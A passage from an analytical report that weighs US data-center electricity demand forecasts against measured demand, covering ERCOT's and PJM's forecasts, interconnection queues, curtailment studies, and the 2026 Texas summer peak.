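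The result depends heavily on the 10.7% growth rate. That is well above the chip industry's average of 6.1% a year over the previous decade, but AI chips are not typical of the industry. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment. In slides for NASEO, the association of state energy officials, Wilson compared the utilities' 90 GW with two outside benchmarks of about 60 and 65 GW, one of them based on chip shipments. Chip supply therefore casts doubt on the utilities' 90 GW but is a poor argument against the 57 GW that London Economics International had called unrealistic, because this later chip-based check found about that much US growth possible.

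### Who gains from a high forecast

Regulated utilities gain from generous forecasts because they earn a return on what they build. PJM's rules add to this incentive by spreading half the cost of major transmission lines across all the region's utilities, so the utility whose forecast justified a line passes much of the bill to its neighbors' customers. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), an environmental group that opposes Georgia Power's expansion plans, adds that utilities have a history of predicting too much growth. Between 2009 and 2023, forecasts by a large sample of utilities did usually exceed what they later generated.

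Gas producers and pipeline companies also gain from high forecasts, which makes their doubts more credible than most. At an industry event, an executive at Williams, a pipeline company, described "double and triple" counting of data center projects, and the president of a shale gas producer said he expected only 10% of the announced projects to go ahead. The head of the power generators' trade association has also warned of irrational exuberance, citing PJM's forecasts, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy.

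The skeptics have interests as well. The Southern Environmental Law Center paid for London Economics International's report. The Maryland office exists to keep bills down. Lovins has spent his career promoting energy efficiency, and Justin Locke, who wrote the opinion article with him, used to develop renewable energy projects.

The chip maker NVIDIA paid for Koomey's 2025 report on electricity demand, and AMD, Amazon and Microsoft have funded other work of his. A report that calms fears about the grid helps these companies get permits and public goodwill, though they also profit from an AI boom, which might seem to favor high forecasts. The funding is a reason to check Koomey's data, most of which come from public filings.

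### Growth in Virginia, little in the national total

*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) came out in February 2025 from Koomey's consultancy and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It found substantial growth in electricity demand in Virginia and Georgia but no sign of explosive growth nationally, where demand was lower in 2023 than in 2022. Forecasts, however, had jumped everywhere. Utilities and grid operators covering about three-quarters of US generation expected 26% growth from 2023 to 2033. PJM expected about 30%, and Georgia Power 75%.

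The report then estimated how much of the growth data centers would cause. It added the highest of EPRI's data center projections from 2024 to a scenario in which Americans switch quickly to electric cars and heating. In that scenario, data centers accounted for 25% of the growth between 2020 and 2030, and about 8% of all US electricity use in 2030.

The 25% figure is out of date. It was meant as an upper bound, but EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) now projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, so even the low case is above the old maximum. The share also depends on how quickly people adopt electric cars and heating. If adoption is slow, data centers will account for more of a smaller total. Koomey's 2026 summary says that data centers "appear to be growing" from a small base and focuses on the forecasts' uncertainty.

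Lovins goes further and argues that AI's effect was barely visible in the data. US electricity use rose by 2% in 2024, while data centers' share went from 4.4% to 4.5%. Lovins and Locke attribute about a twentieth of that year's growth to new data centers. The two shares imply something closer to a tenth, though rounding could explain the gap. Lovins also puts AI at 11% of data centers' power worldwide in 2025, which would be roughly 5 GW. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for AI chips, even if many were idle or not yet installed.

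By Koomey's figures, data centers' share of US electricity use rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. On annual sales of around 3,800 TWh, that is an increase of about 90 TWh. Data centers' use grew quickly, but the national total barely changed because the rest of the economy added little demand.

### A few hours a year

Someone who accepts the demand forecasts can still object to building so many gas plants. If data centers cut their electricity use during the few hours a year when the grid is short of power, many more of them could connect before anyone builds a new plant.

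*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much new load the grid could serve if new customers sometimes cut their use. The study added a constant block of demand to each of 22 grid areas, which together serve 95% of US peak load. Whenever the total would have exceeded the peak that planners already prepare for, the new customers had to cut back. The curtailment rate is the share of their maximum annual energy use that they give up. At 0.25%, a data center loses the equivalent of 22 hours at full power a year. The table shows how much new load fits at each rate.

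| Curtailment rate | Equivalent hours at full power | US, GW | PJM, GW | ERCOT, GW | Average length of a cut, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 | 17.8 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 88 | 126 | 23.6 | 14.7 | 2.5 |

The cuts are mostly partial. In nearly 90% of the hours affected, the new customers keep at least half of their power.

The national totals are larger than most forecasts of data center growth to 2030, but the study left out two important constraints, the limits of transmission lines and the time power plants take to start up and change output. Norris and colleagues say the country will still need new peaking plants and a bigger grid. The spare capacity is also spread across the country, while data centers are concentrated in certain areas. Even at a 1% rate, PJM has room for less than half of the 60 GW that its utilities requested.

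Data centers may not agree to have their power interrupted, either. Ramachandran, Lloyd and Wang argue in *Unmasking the Fear of AI's Energy Demand* that data centers need continuous, dispatchable power. Many have diesel generators that could cover 22 hours of interruption, and air pollution rules often allow the generators to run for a few hundred hours a year. But in a rented building the tenant usually pays the electricity bill, so the landlord gains little from saving power.

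The study weakens Bryce's case for new gas plants more than his case for gas in general. Existing gas plants could supply much of the extra electricity by running harder, but they could not meet a much higher peak in demand. Flexible data centers would keep that peak down.

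## How the forecasts compare with measured demand

Bryce is right that US electricity demand is growing again after a long flat period. Sales were about 3,810 TWh in 2019 and 3,806 TWh in 2021, then rose to 4,051 TWh in 2025. That is a 6.4% increase in four years, compared with 1% in the previous fourteen. But growth since 2021 has averaged only 1.6% a year, far below the postwar rate.

Demand growth has since picked up a little. Demand rose by 2% in 2024, and in the summer of 2025 EIA forecast growth of just over 2% for both 2025 and 2026, according to OK Energy Today's *Nation's electricity peak demand set records twice in July* (2025). Peak demand in the 48 contiguous states reached a record 759 GW on July 29, 2025, 1.9% above the 2024 record. EIA attributed the record to hot weather and an underlying rise in demand.

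US electricity demand is growing 2% a year, which adds about 80 TWh annually. The extra 45 GW that EPRI projects for AI would use 315 TWh a year by 2030, so data centers would have to add roughly 50 TWh of demand each year until then. That could happen without national demand growing any faster than it does now, if data centers made up nearly two-thirds of the growth.

The utilities' forecasts would require much faster growth. Grid Strategies' total of 166 GW of peak growth by 2030 is 22% of the 2025 record peak, or about 4% a year. Peak demand would have to rise by about 33 GW a year, and the record rose by 14 GW from 2024 to 2025.

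### How much of the growth comes from data centers

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, or about 176 TWh. That was some 90 TWh more than in 2020, an increase equal to more than a third of the rise in total US electricity sales between 2019 and 2025, even without counting any growth in data center use after 2023. Data centers are therefore a major cause of the growth in sales, though probably not the only one.

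Estimates for 2024 are much further apart. Lovins's estimate that data centers used 4.5% of US electricity implied that they accounted for about a tenth of that year's growth in demand. Berkeley and Wood Mackenzie counted data center use differently, so subtracting Berkeley's 2023 figure from Wood Mackenzie's 6% for 2024 is invalid. Doing so, an easy mistake with published shares, gives an increase of around 60 TWh, or three-quarters of the year's growth.

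The shares differ because researchers have to estimate them. National statistics don't record data centers' electricity use separately, and utilities mostly bill data centers as commercial customers, along with shops and offices. Berkeley estimates how many servers are installed and how much power each one draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. This method includes server rooms inside office buildings but leaves out cryptocurrency mines.

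Other researchers start from a list of sites. A November 2026 Harvard study, covered by the news site Grist, looked at 403 hyperscale sites, the very large data centers that companies such as Google and Amazon use. A total for those sites excludes the smaller data centers in Berkeley's estimate, so the two shares would differ even if both were correct. Estimating demand from a site's capacity also requires assuming a load factor, and assuming 50% instead of 80% lowers the estimate by more than a third.

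New residents and factories also add to electricity demand in Texas. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, told legislators in July 2026 that Texas was growing "beyond data centers significantly", as Cobler (2026) reported in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*. Electric cars matter less so far. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT expected them to draw at most 636 MW in 2026, and expected rooftop solar to cut the summer peak by about 1,000 MW.

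### ERCOT's forecasts and the peaks so far

ERCOT's long-term forecasts have varied widely. For each forecast, the table gives the yearly growth it implied from the August 2023 record of 85.5 GW and the growth now needed to reach it from the 2026 peak of 91.1 GW.

| Forecast | Peak, GW | Year | Growth per year from 2023 | Growth per year needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 150 | 2030 | 8% | 13% |
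| April 2025, utilities' figures | 218 | 2031 | 12% | 19% |
| April 2025, after ERCOT's discounts | about 145 | 2031 | 7% | 10% |
| April 2026, preliminary | 367.8 | 2032 | 18% | 26% |
| July 2026, ERCOT's chief executive | about 175 | 2032 | 8% | 11% |

Demand grew 2.1% a year from 2023 to 2026. Every forecast in the table therefore requires growth to accelerate sharply, and each year of slow growth raises the rate needed in the remaining years.

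The next table compares the summer peaks with the large loads waiting in ERCOT's interconnection queue.

| Year | Summer peak, GW | Large loads in the queue, GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 85.2 | 63 (end of year) |
| 2025 | 83.7 | 226 (November) |
| 2026 | 91.1 | 446 (April) |

ERCOT's large load queue grew sevenfold, while peak demand grew by 7%. The peaks for 2024 and 2025 come from ERCOT (2025), and the first two queue totals come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

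Most of the queue is very early requests. In April 2026, developers of 321 GW had submitted no studies, according to ERCOT (2026). Another 93.7 GW was under review, and 22 GW had met the main requirements. Only 5.9 GW was running, and another 3.2 GW had permission to start but had not. The Texas Tribune reported that a company only has to fill in an information form to join the queue. ERCOT had designed its process for 40 to 50 projects, but it received 225 new requests in 2025.

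Even the 5.9 GW is high, because ERCOT adds up the highest load each site has ever reached (*Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026), and the sites did not all reach those levels at once. If they had all done so during the July 2026 peak, they would have made up 6.5% of the load. The 5.9 GW covers factories and cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers.

### The forecast that ERCOT disowned

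The forecast of 367.8 GW followed a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, which changed how ERCOT collects figures for large loads. More than 250 GW of the total came from large-load projects that utilities reported. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, distanced himself from the forecast the day ERCOT filed it, calling it "higher than expected future load growth", The Texas Tribune reported. ERCOT (2026) later wrote in its June newsletter that few stakeholders found the number credible for planning.

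This forecast put the summer 2026 peak at about 112 GW, according to Utility Dive, an energy trade publication, but the actual peak was 21 GW lower. An error that large, only three months ahead, is strong evidence that the utilities' figures included many projects that were far from ready to draw power.

ERCOT's staff did far better with their short-term forecasts. In April they expected a summer peak of 90.5 to 98 GW, and in June they forecast 92.2 GW, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Texas grid operators project confidence despite expectation to break energy demand records* (2026). The June forecast was about 1 GW too high. But its accuracy is little evidence that forecasts for 2032 will be accurate, because almost every data center that will run in August has already been built by June.

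The forecast from April 2025, which ERCOT had discounted, is harder to judge. ERCOT expected annual energy use to grow by an average of 13.6% a year from 2025 to 2031. Demand grew by 5.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *By the Numbers* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026), a bulletin from the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a research group that favors renewable energy. That is well below 13.6% but well above the 3.1% average for 2014 to 2024. Growth could still speed up if the largest campuses open late in the forecast period.

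ERCOT offered the utility commission two ways to fix the 2026 forecast. It could discount requests by the share of past projects that went ahead, much as it had done in 2025, or it could count the firmest projects in a new group study called Batch Zero. The commission chose the second option in June. Developers need land and financing to enter the study. ERCOT then sorts their projects into "base load", which it treats as settled, and "studied load", for which it still has to work out how much power the grid can deliver.

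This should remove most speculative projects, but it could make forecasts too low. A forecast for 2032 that counts only projects that were firm in 2026 would miss data centers that developers have not yet planned in detail.

The official revision was late because ERCOT wanted to finish classifying the projects first, as it told the commission in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). Meanwhile, so many figures were in circulation that anyone citing "ERCOT's forecast" in late 2026 could support either side of the argument. Vegas told a state Senate committee in July to expect about 175 GW by 2032. In September, DiGangi cited an ERCOT forecast of 154 GW by 2035 in *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (2026). An unconfirmed figure for the revision is 111 GW, which would mean growth of just 3% a year from the 2023 record.

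### Why one summer's peak is a weak test

As of September 2025, peak electricity demand in Texas had fallen two years in a row. By July 2026 it was 9%, or 7.4 GW, higher. Much of that increase came from the heat rather than from new data centers.

The record of July 22, 2026 came during a spell of triple-digit temperatures across the state, according to S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026). Dallas then had its third-warmest August since records began in 1899, at 4.1°F above normal, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Temperature & Precipitation Review August 2026* (2026). Since 2023 was also a hot year, the 5.6 GW increase from summer 2023 to summer 2026 is a fairer guide to the trend than the jump from 2025.

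Some large customers also switch off when ERCOT measures the peak. Texas charges them for transmission based on how much power they use at the moment of highest demand in each month from June to September. A cryptocurrency mine that correctly guesses these moments and shuts down can avoid most of that charge for a year. If flexible loads run at half power during peak hours, as ERCOT assumes, they lower the measured peak by about 1.9 GW. They cut back further, to 15% of full power, in the evening hours when solar output has dropped and other power plants are under the most strain.

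Customers normally make such cuts on the hottest summer days, but demand on July 22 still set a record, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust*. So the peak can overstate demand growth because of the weather and understate it because of these cuts, and the two effects may not cancel out.

Average load avoids the second problem. Mey (2026) reported in the EIA analysis *Weekly average load in ERCOT continues near record high* that ERCOT's load averaged a record 74.5 GW in the week ending August 22, 2026. That was 4.5 GW more than in the highest week of 2023. A data center running day and night adds about as much to the weekly average as to the peak, so rises of 4.5 GW in the average and 5.6 GW in the peak are what one would expect if much of the new load ran around the clock. But a long heat wave also raises the weekly average by keeping air conditioners on all night, and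 EIA attributed the record to sustained high temperatures.

The nine-month growth of 5.4% is the best of these measures because it includes the mild months. It also supports Bryce's argument more than the peaks do. At that rate, Texas's electricity use would double in about 13 years. ERCOT's forecasts imply that peak demand will double much sooner.

### PJM

PJM runs the grid that serves Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Its record peak demand is 165.6 GW, from the summer of 2006. Demand came near that level in 2026, according to the Texas energy analyst Doug Lewin, whom DiGangi quotes. The grid therefore went two decades without a new record, even though data centers were growing there for much of that time.

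In January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast for the 2027 peak from 164 GW to 160 GW after it began checking large loads for signs of activity. PJM had already served a peak of about 160 GW during a heat wave in June 2025. Its forecasts assume normal weather, so 160 GW in 2027 would still be growth, but one hot or mild week could easily make that growth hard to see in the measured peaks.

PJM still expects its peak to grow by 17%, or roughly 27 GW, by 2030. That is 3% to 4% a year, slower than any of ERCOT's growth rates in the table. The increase is less than half of the 60 GW that its utilities requested, so on this point PJM agrees with the skeptics. But 27 GW in a few years would be a drastic change for a system whose peak had not risen since 2006.

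The first real test will come in the summer of 2027, when measured demand can be compared with the 160 GW forecast. Most of the disputed forecasts, for PJM and for Texas, are for 2030 or later.

### How Texas met the record

The 2026 summer also gives some evidence on whether gas has to supply the growth. At 6 p.m. on July 22, the hour of record demand, solar plants produced 28.7 GW, or 31.5% of what Texas was using. Two hours later, as the sun set, batteries supplied 11.4 GW, second only to gas, according to Wamsted and Feaster. ERCOT had more than 20 GW to spare at the peak and did not ask anyone to save power.

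Texas had nearly doubled its solar capacity to 41 GW and quadrupled its battery capacity to 22 GW since 2023, which kept prices low. From June to September, the day-ahead price rose above $125 per megawatt-hour on five days, compared with 75 days in the same months of 2023. It peaked at $229, compared with $4,213 three years earlier.

Bryce's argument for elimination looks weaker after this summer, because solar and batteries covered a record peak that many people would have expected gas to meet. But the summer did not refute it, since gas was still the largest source on the evening of July 22, and state regulators told legislators that Texas needs more gas plants for the hours after sunset. The summer also did not show how the grid would perform in a long winter freeze.

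### Delays and the Texas pause

Whether demand reaches the forecast levels depends on how many data centers open and when. In early 2026, developers canceled enough projects to shrink ERCOT's queue slightly, but it soon grew again. The larger obstacle in Texas is now political, since Governor Abbott halted all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid on August 3, 2026, until the state had audited the proposals.

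Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research firm BloombergNEF estimated the pause could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost their developers up to $15 billion. The 49.8 GW is more than eight times the large load running in April. Some of those data centers would probably have been late or failed without the pause, so the estimate is better read as the capacity at risk of delay than as the delay Abbott's order will cause.

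ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers for the Texas governor's audit, according to KWBU's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). On September 3, ERCOT gave utilities a provisional classification of each Batch Zero project, the law firm Baker Botts explained in *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). The audit is due by December 10, 2026, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026), and the results of the Batch Zero study are due by April 2027.

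The audit should give a much better count of serious projects than the queue does. But the pause will make the next measurements harder to interpret. If large loads in Texas grow slowly in 2027, it could be because developers never intended to build or because the state would not let them connect.

The board of Loudoun County, at the center of the Northern Virginia data center cluster, also voted in September to pause new data center applications, according to the trade publication DCD. The pause does not affect data centers that are already running and mostly reduces openings several years from now.

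Forecasters have kept raising their national numbers anyway, and BloombergNEF now expects US data center demand to reach 194 GW by 2035. Aterio found 58 GW under construction, less than a third of that. Even counting existing data centers, much of the 194 GW would have to come from sites where construction hasn't started.
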